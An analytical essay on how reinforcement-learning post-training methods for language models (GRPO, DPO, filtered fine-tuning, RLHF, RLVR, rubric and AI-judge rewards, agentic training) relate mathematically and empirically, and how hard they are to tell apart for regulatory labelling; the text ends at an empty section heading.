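GRPO looks quite different, but it turns out to make the same kind of comparison. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the clipping never takes effect, and the trainer treats each rollout as a single unit. Let a group of $K$ rollouts contain $m$ successes and $n$ failures. GRPO's formula then gives every success an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and every failure $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Write $\bar s^+$ for the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ over the successes and $\bar s^-$ for the average over the failures. Adding up the group gives

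$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(m\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{m}}\;\bar s^+-n\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{n}}\;\bar s^-\Big)=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s^+-\bar s^-\big)$$

So GRPO makes successes more probable and failures less probable, with equal total weight on each. With one success in four, that weight is $\sqrt3/4$, or 0.43. The difference between the success and failure averages equals the average difference over all success-failure pairs. For a single pair, DPO applies the same difference with its own positive weight, $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agent trajectories, building on *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025). *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar contrast while keeping the clipping.

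GRPO and DPO are most alike when there are two rollouts. If one succeeds and the other fails, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO's step is then $\tfrac12(s^+-s^-)$, where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the successful and failed rollouts. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's first step on the same pair is $0.05(s^+-s^-)$. This step has the same direction and a tenth of the length, a difference that a higher learning rate could make up. If both rollouts succeed or both fail, GRPO's advantages are zero and DPO has no pair to learn from.

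Even with only two rollouts per prompt, the estimate of how hard a prompt is improves over many updates. If the model succeeds a quarter of the time, a successful rollout has a 75% chance of being paired with a failure, which gives it an advantage of +1. Otherwise its advantage is 0, so the average is 0.75. A failed rollout averages −0.25. A very large group would give +1.73 and −0.58, which are the same averages divided by the standard deviation, 0.433. On average, two-rollout GRPO therefore behaves like the variants that subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

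### Two rollouts against sixteen

Wu and colleagues tested whether the comparison alone is enough. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using either two or sixteen rollouts per problem. Each run made ten passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, which produced about 150,000 rollouts with two per problem and 1.2 million with sixteen. On five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained with two rollouts reached 98.1% of the average performance of those trained with sixteen, in 21% of the training time.

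The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the MATH dataset, averaged 75.2% on MATH-500 with two rollouts and 75.9% with sixteen. On AMC 2023, it scored higher with two rollouts (64.6%) than with sixteen (61.8%), but after training on another dataset it scored lower with two (64.8%) than with sixteen (69.7%). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the paper as showing that two rollouts match or beat sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks. This slightly overstates the result, because two rollouts had the higher average accuracy in only 6 of 25 comparisons, though most of the gaps were small.

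The experiment also changed more than the group size. To keep 512 rollouts in every batch, Wu and colleagues used 256 prompts with two rollouts each, compared with 32 prompts with sixteen each. The two-rollout runs therefore made fewer updates, so the researchers raised the learning rate eightfold for those runs. These changes are a sensible way to save computation, but they make it harder to say how much of the result comes from the pairwise comparison.

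Other experiments found drawbacks to small groups. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the training objective fluctuated rapidly with groups of two, and less with groups of four and eight. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 and found that models trained with the largest groups learned most from a given number of problems. For a given amount of computation, small groups did better when that amount was low and large groups did better when it was high. These findings fit with Wu and colleagues' results if a group mainly supplies comparisons, because averaging over more comparisons still reduces noise.

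### Where the equivalence stops

DPO and GRPO share an optimization direction when there is only one pair, but generally not when there are several, so the conclusion by Truong and colleagues that DPO preserves GRPO's "optimization direction" doesn't hold in general. With one success and three failures, GRPO gives the three pairings equal weight. If the model has already learned to rank one pair correctly, with a margin $\Delta$ of 2, while the other two are still at 0, DPO weights the learned pair by $0.12\beta$ and each of the others by $0.5\beta$. Both methods add up the same three differences, but in different proportions, so the totals generally point in different directions.

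*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies a stricter test to 33 methods. The test either reduces a method's loss to a standard form or produces a counterexample. Ten methods, including DPO, reduce to the same form, but GRPO fails. The counterexample has four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, their advantages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. If it contains all four, the gap between the same two responses falls to about 0.91. (The paper prints 0.89 because it rounds the standard deviation.) The second response's advantage rises from −1 to about +0.40, so GRPO would make that response less probable in the small group and more probable in the large one. In DPO, the margin between two responses doesn't depend on the other responses.

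The methods also measure change from different starting points. DPO normally keeps the same reference model throughout, so its weight on a pair shrinks as the trained model comes to favor the preferred response more strongly than the reference does. GRPO's ratio compares the current model with the one that generated the latest batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* writes two-rollout GRPO as a DPO loss with that recent model as the reference. This approximation is good just after the model generates the pair, when $\Delta$ is zero, and gets worse as updates accumulate on the same data.

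The largest practical difference is in the data. Basic DPO keeps training on the pairs it was given, even after the model has stopped producing anything like them. GRPO, as developers usually run it, generates new rollouts and learns from the model's current mistakes. Neither loss requires this difference, however. Developers often run DPO on new data, and Yao et al. argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that the basic method behind GRPO can also be understood as learning from data that another policy produced.

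### DPO on fresh outputs and checked answers

In iterative DPO, the developer trains on a set of pairs, has the improved model generate new responses, collects new judgments and trains again. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a version in which the current model writes two answers to each prompt and a ranking model called PairRM picks the better one. This version also resets the reference model to the current model at the start of each round, which returns every weight to $\beta/2$. Online DPO generates new responses for every update. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) names nine online and iterative methods and notes that, strictly speaking, they are only partly online because they collect data in batches.

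Preference pairs can come from an answer-checking program instead of a person or a model of people's preferences. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used such pairs to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. For each problem, the software picked one correct response at random as preferred and one incorrect response as rejected. It skipped problems where the responses were all correct or all wrong, which are the cases where GRPO's advantages are zero. In a separate experiment on chat prompts, a reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair.

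They also varied how often the model that generated the responses received the latest weights. The figures below are accuracy on Math500 and win rates judged by GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval chat test.

| Training method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
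| DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

In mathematics, refreshing the data changed the score by about five points, while switching from online DPO to GRPO barely changed it. The standard errors are above one point, so the order of the last few rows means little. In chat, fresh data added about 30 points to DPO's score. GRPO scored below online DPO on that test but above it on another chat test judged by GPT-4o. All these results come from one starting model of modest size, but they suggest that a regulator who wanted to know how a developer had trained a model would learn more from the source and age of the responses than from the name of the loss.

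*Coverage Improvement* offers a theoretical reason. An offline learner sees only responses the starting model was likely to write, which may contain little information about the better responses training is supposed to reach. The paper proves a lower bound on the data any such learner needs, and finds an exponential gap in overhead between offline and on-policy learning.

The mathematics experiment is hard to label. Its loss makes it preference optimization, although no person expressed a preference. A program checked the answers, as in RLVR, and the model trained on its own fresh output, as in most reinforcement learning. A developer who had to choose between "DPO" and "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" on a form would have to leave out part of how the model was trained.

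### DPO on agent sessions

DPO can also compare whole sessions in which a model uses tools. The probability of a session includes factors for what the tools returned. These factors are the same under the trained model and the reference model, so they cancel in DPO's ratios, leaving only the probabilities of the model's own words. If the training software masks the tool output, it can therefore handle a forty-turn repair session much like a chat reply.

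The derivation carries over less well. Its optimum, $\pi^*$, makes every high-reward session more probable, including the parts that the environment supplied. Suppose a search engine returns a useful page 70% of the time and useful pages lead to success. Under $\pi^*$, it would return them more often, but changing the model cannot make that happen. The formula is exact only when the environment always gives the same result for the same actions. A related problem arises if the drift penalty applies turn by turn. Each situation then has its own normalizing constant, and the constants no longer cancel when two sessions take different paths. DMPO, a 2024 variant of DPO for language agents, changed the penalty to make the constant independent of the situation and adjusted for differences in session length.

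Later work applied DPO to agents in two different ways. OffSeeker was designed to avoid the expense of running a research agent throughout training. Its model, already fine-tuned on demonstrations, made several attempts at each research task. Each of the two highest-scoring attempts was then paired with each of the two lowest-scoring, and only pairs whose scores clearly differed were kept. This gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. The agent had finished acting in its environment before the DPO stage began, so a regulator who examined only that stage would find a fixed dataset and an ordinary DPO loss.

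Truong and colleagues instead collect the sessions during training. For each question, the current model plans four attempts with tools that include web search and a Python interpreter. GPT-4o judges whether each final answer is correct, and long sessions and frequent tool calls slightly lower the score. The best and worst attempts form a preference pair. The paper presents DPO as a way to avoid GRPO's repeated sampling from the current policy, yet this procedure samples from the current policy for every batch. It differs from what people usually call agentic reinforcement learning only in its loss.

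Their results also show that methods with a shared gradient can perform quite differently in practice. Plain session-level DPO scored 61.6% on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several searches, and 21.3% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Flow-GRPO, an existing version of GRPO for the same agent system, scored 69.6% and 33.1%. DPO also trailed on the other two benchmarks. It overtook Flow-GRPO only after Truong and colleagues added comparisons between matching steps of the two sessions, which raised its scores to 76.0% and 36.2%. Giving difficult steps extra weight then raised them to 81.6% and 41.7%. As with GRPO, part of the difficulty was that one verdict on a whole session gives little information about which step deserved it.

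A developer using this method could answer "no" when asked about agentic reinforcement learning and cite the original DPO paper in support. The answer would be misleading even if it were sincere.

### The argument that GRPO is filtered fine-tuning

Filtered fine-tuning, also known as rejection sampling, is simpler than DPO. The model generates several responses to each prompt, a checker or reward model picks the good ones, and the developer runs SFT on those. STaR, an early example, kept the model's written reasoning when it led to the right answer and repeated the process. RFT sampled many solutions from a fine-tuned model and trained on the accepted ones in a single round. RAFT, ReST and ReST-EM vary the method by ranking the responses with a reward function, weighting them by reward, or restarting from the original model in each round.

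Filtered fine-tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only a model's successful rollouts, is close to reinforcement learning. SFT and REINFORCE apply the same update to a successful rollout, and failures contribute nothing to the REINFORCE update if they earn 0 reward and there is no baseline. The first update is therefore the same in both methods, apart from its size. After that, they differ only if the developer keeps training on the old successes instead of generating new rollouts, as REINFORCE would.

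Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, extend the comparison to GRPO and argue that the usual way of modeling language model training removes most of what makes a problem one of reinforcement learning. Their argument has two premises:

- **The state is only the text so far.** After the model writes a token, the next state is the old text with that token added. Nothing uncertain happens outside the model. The whole response can then count as a single choice, like pulling one lever on a slot machine after reading the prompt, a setting that specialists call a contextual bandit.
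- **Every token gets equal credit.** A checker gives one reward at the end, and GRPO never estimates which intermediate steps made success more likely.

They then simplify GRPO's objective by dropping the penalty for drifting from the reference model, assuming the ratios stay within the clipping range, and moving the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for every token. With a binary reward, the objective splits into a sum over correct responses with a positive weight and a sum over incorrect responses with a negative weight. They call this filtered iterative SFT because training raises the probability of responses that pass the filter, and the model then generates more responses.

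The algebra is correct, but the name "fine-tuning" is open to dispute. Ordinary SFT never trains a model to make a text less probable. When the filtered method does this to failed responses, it is hard to distinguish from REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1, and one could as easily conclude that this kind of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning. The method also differs from GRPO in giving successes and failures equal weight on every prompt. GRPO gives each success more weight than each failure on prompts that the model usually fails, and less on prompts that it usually passes.

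Samineni and colleagues tested the claim on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. All methods generated five responses per question. The table shows accuracy for two small Qwen models.

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
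| GRPO without the drift penalty | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Filtered, successes only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Filtered, failures only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Filtered, both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

On GSM8K, all the methods perform about equally well, including training only on failures, so the benchmark does little to separate them. One of the larger models, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, rose from 0.07% to 82.4% with GRPO and to 83.7% with the filtered method. A model already trained for mathematics should not start near zero, so much of the gain probably came from learning the answer format the checker expected.

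The Countdown results are more informative. The smaller model did best when trained on successful responses alone. The larger model scored 18 points lower with that method than with GRPO, and 5.5 points lower than GRPO when trained on both successes and failures, a sizable gap on about 1,000 test problems. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, however, all three methods scored between 54.9% and 56.9%. The evidence suggests that the methods are closely related, particularly when the filtered method also uses failures, but it doesn't show that developers could always swap one for another.

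The premise about equal credit can also encourage longer incorrect responses, because GRPO's original formula divides each response's contribution by its length. An incorrect response with an advantage of −0.58 is penalized by 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but by only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. On Countdown, incorrect responses grew much longer under GRPO and under the filtered method that used failures, but not under the filtered method that used only successes. Samineni and colleagues think people have mistaken some of this growth for better reasoning.

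### When the environment supplies part of the text

These experiments involve no tools. If a model runs a program and reads the output, the text so far no longer consists only of the model's own choices. The output may be unpredictable, and the environment may contain files or web pages the model hasn't seen. The model can't choose a complete response in advance, because the right next action depends on what comes back. The slot-machine comparison then applies only if the lever is a whole strategy for responding to every possible result. A calculator is a borderline case. It adds text the model didn't write, but the same input always produces the same output, so the model's choices still determine the whole session.

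Equal credit is a feature of the algorithm, and tools don't change it. The reduction fails only for methods that give each turn its own advantage, such as RTPO, however simple the tools are.

Ordinary agentic GRPO therefore still reduces to weighted fine-tuning, although half of the argument for calling the task a bandit problem no longer applies. A developer could collect successful coding sessions, mask the tool output, fine-tune on the rest and repeat. The developer could accurately call each round SFT, but by the same algebra, training over several rounds would reward success at acting in an environment.

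GRPO is still not equivalent to SFT on a fixed set of demonstrations. The filtered method in *RL in Name Only* keeps generating responses from the current model, and the paper attributes the value of reinforcement learning to that exploration and to filtering by outcome. It also suggests that such training may only refine abilities the base model already has. The algebra alone can't establish this, because each round samples from a model that the previous round has changed.

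Suppose the starting model solves a task 1% of the time. Eight attempts have about an 8% chance of including a success. If training on easier tasks raises the rate to 10%, another eight attempts have a 57% chance. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the model never falls below its initial success rate, attempts spread over training are at least as likely to produce a success as the same number made at the start. For agents, fresh sessions also contain the model's current mistakes and their results, which demonstrations by a more skilled agent may rarely include.

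On-policy sampling can't distinguish reinforcement learning from other training either, since on-policy distillation uses it without any reward for success. It is also a matter of degree, because a developer may filter the starting model's sessions once, refresh them every few weeks or generate new ones for each update. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, DPO worked as well with responses up to 100 updates old as with new responses for every update. A rule that required new responses for every update would therefore exclude training that worked just as well.

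## Rewards from people, programs and written criteria

RLHF and RLVR are named after the source of the reward, so a rule might try to separate them by that source. In their original forms, RLHF scores each response with a model trained on people's choices, while RLVR checks it with a program. Developers now also use many rewards that fit neither description well, and in 2026 DeepSeek dropped the standard kind of preference model from its main series.

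### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual reward model as a language model with one small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single score. Training fits the scores to people's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula from the DPO derivation:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

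Here $y_c\succ y_r$ means that the person prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. If the first response scores 3.1 and the second scores 2.1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so a score of 3.1 does not measure quality by itself.

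In this standard form, people finish their part before reinforcement learning begins. The formula also doesn't require that people make the choices. Lambert discusses reward models trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and classes them as ordinary Bradley–Terry models. A run that used such a model would follow the same procedure as RLHF without using human preferences.

### Checking with a program

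RLVR, as *Tülu 3* introduced it, keeps the RLHF objective and changes only the reward, which is a fixed amount if a program accepts the response and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment with the same main title as Lambert's book, attributes the uncertainty in RLHF mainly to noisy and varied human judgments. A program's judgments are usually less noisy, but training can be difficult because the model may rarely earn a reward.

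Even a strict definition of RLVR can allow rewards that depend on a learned model. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) requires a deterministic signal that a program can check, and its examples include rewarding an image if its CLIP similarity passes a fixed threshold. CLIP is a neural network trained to match images with text, so the program checks only whether the network's score passes the threshold. By the same reasoning, a developer could give a reward of 1 whenever an ordinary preference model's score is above 2 and call that reward verifiable.

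The reward's source also doesn't determine what the model learns. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same PPO settings and 5,000 prompts per run, changing only the prompts and the reward. The preference model never had access to a reference answer.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
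| None (starting model) | – | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat | Preference model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

On mathematics prompts, the preference model improved mathematical performance nearly as much as the rule did, though the rule kept a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may have learned to recognize correctness to some degree. The third row is RLHF by its reward and reasoning RL by its purpose, so a developer could truthfully report either. *Endogenous Reprompting* (2026) describes another hybrid, called reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning, as in most RLVR, and a learned reward model scores the response.

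### A model that compares answers

A program can easily check that 42 equals 42, but it may treat "$x>3$" and "$(3,\infty)$" as different answers even though they describe the same set. Developers therefore sometimes give a language model the reference answer and ask whether the response matches it.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 answers on which OpenAI's o3 disagreed with math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker. People found o3 right in 94% of these cases. The sample makes math-verify look worse than it is in ordinary use, because it leaves out every answer on which the two agreed.

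A small Qwen model averaged 13.3 across several benchmarks before training. After training on problems whose answers were equations, matrices and similar objects, it averaged 16.3 with math-verify as the checker and 31.8 with a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The choice of checker mattered much less when the training problems had mostly numerical answers, with averages ranging from 28.7 to 30.5.

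*General-Reasoner* (2025) used verdicts from Google's Gemini to train a third checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that compares short answers. This checker had judged 83% of the disputed answers correctly, but it lowered the Qwen model's average on the harder problems to 9.5.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) calls training with such a judge RLVR. Aggarwal and colleagues' formal definition of RLVR also allows the checker to be a model, although their introduction describes RLVR as dependent on rules. The name RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, would be just as accurate, because an AI model decides the reward. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* lists reference answers written by experts, extracted from pre-training text and generated by language models. When a language model generates the reference, "verifiable" means only that one model judged the response to agree with another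 model's answer.

Some methods use a reference answer without a judge. *DARL* (2026) describes "verifier-free" rewards that depend on the probability the model being trained assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. *RLFR* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines RLVR by deterministic verification, then adds a reward that a second network computes from the model's internal states, and presents the result as an extension of RLVR.

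### Grading against a written rubric

Many tasks have no reference answer to match. A medical reply might need to name a likely cause, recommend urgent care and avoid alarming the patient. A rubric lists such criteria with weights, and a judge model decides which ones the response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

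where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which worked better in most of their tests.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is the special case of a rubric reward with a single criterion that a program can check. This is mathematically correct, but not every rubric reward is verifiable, since no program can settle whether a reply is likely to alarm someone. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call rubric rewards "semi-verifiable" and list "RL with rubrics as rewards" alongside RLHF and RLVR. The label RLAIF also fits, because the judge is a model. If physicians wrote the rubric, as they did for the medical test HealthBench, the reward also reflects human feedback, although nobody compared two responses.

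*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the judge matters even when the rubric stays the same. But it is hard to predict which judge will train the best model. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as judges and used 12 of them in further experiments, measuring how closely each agreed with three leading models. On the hard HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score, 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge gave one of the best results, while an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with Qwen3 8B as its judge ended up worse than before training.

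A smaller judge can also work better than a larger one. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 1.7 billion parameters raised a model's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge with 8 billion parameters raised it only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to grade.

Rubrics are also used for tasks that have right answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize faulty reasoning steps even when the final answer is correct. It also describes a run that combined rubric rewards with verifiable rewards and did better than runs that used either alone.

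### Rubrics that a model writes

Writing criteria for thousands of prompts is slow, so developers often have a model do it. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt for their main experiments, based on a reference answer. In a separate comparison, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
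|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference | 35.9% |

The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly beat rating against a reference, but the gap is only 0.3 points. Letting the rubric writer see a reference answer produced the larger gain. This suggests that much of the useful information was in the reference, which experts or stronger models had written.

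The model that writes the rubric can also be trained with reinforcement learning. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains a small model to write criteria from the instruction alone, using SFT and then reinforcement learning, and gives the judge tools for checking them. *CDRRM* (2026) derives rubrics from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the same kind of data that a Bradley–Terry model uses. The natural label for both methods is rubrics, but RLHF would also be a fair description of *CDRRM* when people chose the preferred responses, because its rubrics then turn human preferences into a reward.

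### Reward models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model's judgments of responses are also outputs, so a developer can reward the model for judging well. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) applies RLVR, in the strict sense, to judging mathematics solutions. The model reads a proposed solution and labels it correct or incorrect, and a rule rewards it if the label matches the known result.

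Aggarwal and colleagues used a similar method to build a reward model. A small Qwen model, the policy, wrote solutions to difficult problems, and GPT-OSS-120B marked each one correct or incorrect. They then trained a larger Qwen model as a judge on about 19,000 of these examples, with a reward of 1 whenever its mark agreed with GPT-OSS-120B's. Finally, they used the judge's scores as the reward for the small model. They call the judge's training RLVR and the whole method a special case of RLAIF. A developer who answered "yes" to a question about RLVR might therefore be describing how it trained the judge, while the released model learned from AI feedback.

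*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and uses the model being trained as the judge too. DeepSeek still relies on rules and test cases for tasks where they can determine whether an answer is right. For other tasks, developers had usually collected many human judgments to train a scalar reward model, the Bradley–Terry kind that outputs only a number. DeepSeek replaced it with a generative reward model, a language model that writes its evaluation, guided by rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its other abilities. DeepSeek reports better performance with only a small set of human annotations, but its description of the method gives neither the size of that set nor the reward the judge receives.

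DeepSeek presents this as a replacement for RLHF. The labels "rubric-based reinforcement learning", "RLAIF" and "self-rewarding" also fit. Whether "RLHF" still applies depends on its definition. Aggarwal and colleagues reserve the term for a scalar reward model trained on human preferences, which excludes DeepSeek-V4. A broader definition that covers any reward shaped partly by people's judgments would include it because of the annotations. If a declaration form used "RLHF" without defining it, a developer that still trains on human judgments could therefore sincerely answer "no".

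### One essay prompt and four graders

Suppose the prompt asks for 250 to 300 words on whether towns should ban cars from their centers, and the model writes four essays:

- Essay A has 290 words, a clear position and a specific example.
- Essay B has 420 words, a clear position and a specific example, and answers an objection.
- Essay C has 300 words, a clear position and an answer to an objection, but no example.
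- Essay D has 180 words and only states a position.

The rubric uses the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*. A clear position is essential (1.0), answering an objection is important (0.7), and an example is optional (0.3). Essay A earns (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. The word-count rule gives 1 to an essay of the requested length and 0 to any other. The scores from the person and the preference model are invented. GRPO's advantages are in brackets.

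| Grader | A | B | C | D | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, out of 10 | 7 (+0.47) | 9 (+1.41) | 4 (−0.94) | 4 (−0.94) | RLHF, broadly defined |
| Preference model | 1.2 (+0.25) | 2.2 (+1.52) | 0.2 (−1.02) | 0.4 (−0.76) | RLHF |
| Rubric with an AI judge | 0.65 (−0.53) | 1.0 (+1.31) | 0.85 (+0.53) | 0.5 (−1.31) | Rubric rewards or RLAIF |
| Word-count rule | 1 (+1) | 0 (−1) | 1 (+1) | 0 (−1) | RLVR |

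The choice of grader affects what the model learns. Three of the graders make essay B more probable, and the word-count rule makes it less probable. That rule is the only fully verifiable reward here, but it is the least informative about writing. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains models to give feedback on essays, uses a rubric because it considers a single binary rule too coarse and preference judgments too subjective.

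A developer could also add the word limit to the rubric as a fourth criterion, which would make part of the reward verifiable and leave the rest to judgment. The training isn't agentic with any of these graders, because the model writes one essay and stops.

### Whether the source of reward tracks agency

If program-checked rewards went with agents and preference rewards with chatbots, a regulator could use the source of reward as a shortcut. But each source turns up in both settings:

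| Source of reward | One response | Many actions, with results in between |
|---|---|---|
| Program or fixed rule | Checking a math answer | Running hidden tests after a coding session |
| Preference model | Chat replies; mathematics in Yin and colleagues' experiment | Atari games in 2017; web browsing in 2021 |
| AI judge with a reference answer | Equations and matrices in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment | Web search |
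| AI judge without a reference answer | Medical replies graded by rubric | Robot control |

The web search example comes from *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025). The model searches, reads the results and searches again until it is ready to answer. A language model judge then compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, which GRPO applies to every step. The judge needs only these two answers, so its task would be the same if the model had answered from memory.

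*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used the same kind of AI judge for robotics and mathematics. For a simulated robot handling a ketchup bottle, the judge scored the robot's progress from ten images of each attempt. For mathematics, the judge's preferences among a model's answers added a small amount to the reward for correctness.

A checker can also use software that the model being trained does not. A developer may grade a program by running it in a sandbox, but the model cannot act on the result if it has already finished writing and never sees it. Similarly, the judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* uses tools to take actions that the model being graded does not.

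One could argue that fast automatic checking makes long agent training practical, so the two go together even if neither requires the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls RLVR the dominant approach for both reasoning models and agentic systems. The time needed for human grading is a serious constraint. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 96,000 rollouts, the work would take 16,000 hours.

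But some language models can now grade cheaply too. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded for HealthBench replies, grading 96,000 rollouts would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $43 with Gemma 4 26B. An agent's session may be far longer than a medical reply, so grading one would cost more if the judge had to read all of it, but Jin and colleagues' judge read only the final answer.

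In *Cycle-Consistent Search*, An, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that reference answers are too costly or simply unavailable in specialized and fast-changing fields, and they train a search agent without them. Their software removes the agent's final answer and hides the names in its search queries, and a second model tries to reconstruct the original question from what remains. The agent receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The trained agents performed about as well as agents trained with reference answers. The reward uses neither human preferences nor a check that the answer is correct, so the method is neither RLHF nor RLVR, although the training is plainly agentic.

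The objection is right that training agents at scale requires a score that doesn't take a person's time for every session. But preference models provide such scores for chatbots, and answer checkers provide them for arithmetic. A rule that treated RLVR as a sign of agentic training would therefore include a model trained only to solve equations and miss a web-browsing agent trained on people's preferences.

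## When training involves acting in an environment

The source of the reward doesn't show whether training was agentic, so a regulator has to look at the training setting. Zhang and colleagues formalize that setting as a different kind of decision problem from preference-based training. Most of the differences they list depend on how a researcher describes a run, but the differences rest on one fact that a developer can check in its stored rollouts.

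### One step or many

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning (RL) task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, a reward and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent can't see the whole state and acts on observations of it. Zhang and colleagues model preference-based training as an MDP with a single step and agentic RL as a POMDP with many steps.

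| Element | Preference-based training | Agentic RL |
|---|---|---|
| State | One prompt, $s_0$, which the model sees in full | A changing state, $s_t$, of which the model sees only an observation, $o_t$ |
| Action | Text | Text, or a command to a tool or environment |
| Transition | The response always ends the episode | $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, which may involve chance |
| Reward | One score, $r(a)$ | A score for finishing, and possibly others for progress |
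| Objective | The expected score | The expected total of discounted rewards |

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a program. The state includes every file in the sandbox, while the observation is whatever the last command printed. The agent can write ordinary text or issue a command, which the software recognizes by the special markers around it. Some commands fetch information and others change the environment. The agent might earn a small reward for fixing one function and a larger one for finishing the repair. The objective is the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less.

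The best argument for a real boundary here is that many-step training can reward an action for what it reveals. Suppose the fault is equally likely to be in either of two files, and the prompt gives no clue which. A model that must answer at once can only guess, so its expected reward is 0.5 however well it reasons. If it can open a file first, it can find the fault and then repair it. With a discount factor of 0.95, opening the file earns 0 and the repair earns 0.95 × 1, so opening the file first is worth 0.95 in total. In one-step training, a response that only asked to open the file would end the episode with a reward of 0, so training would make such responses less likely.

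*ArCHer* (2024), an early method for multi-turn reinforcement learning, makes a similar contrast for conversation. A model trained on single turns learns to answer a request immediately, so it packs as much information as possible into its reply. Training on the whole conversation can reward a question that leads to a better answer two turns later.

### How many steps a rollout has

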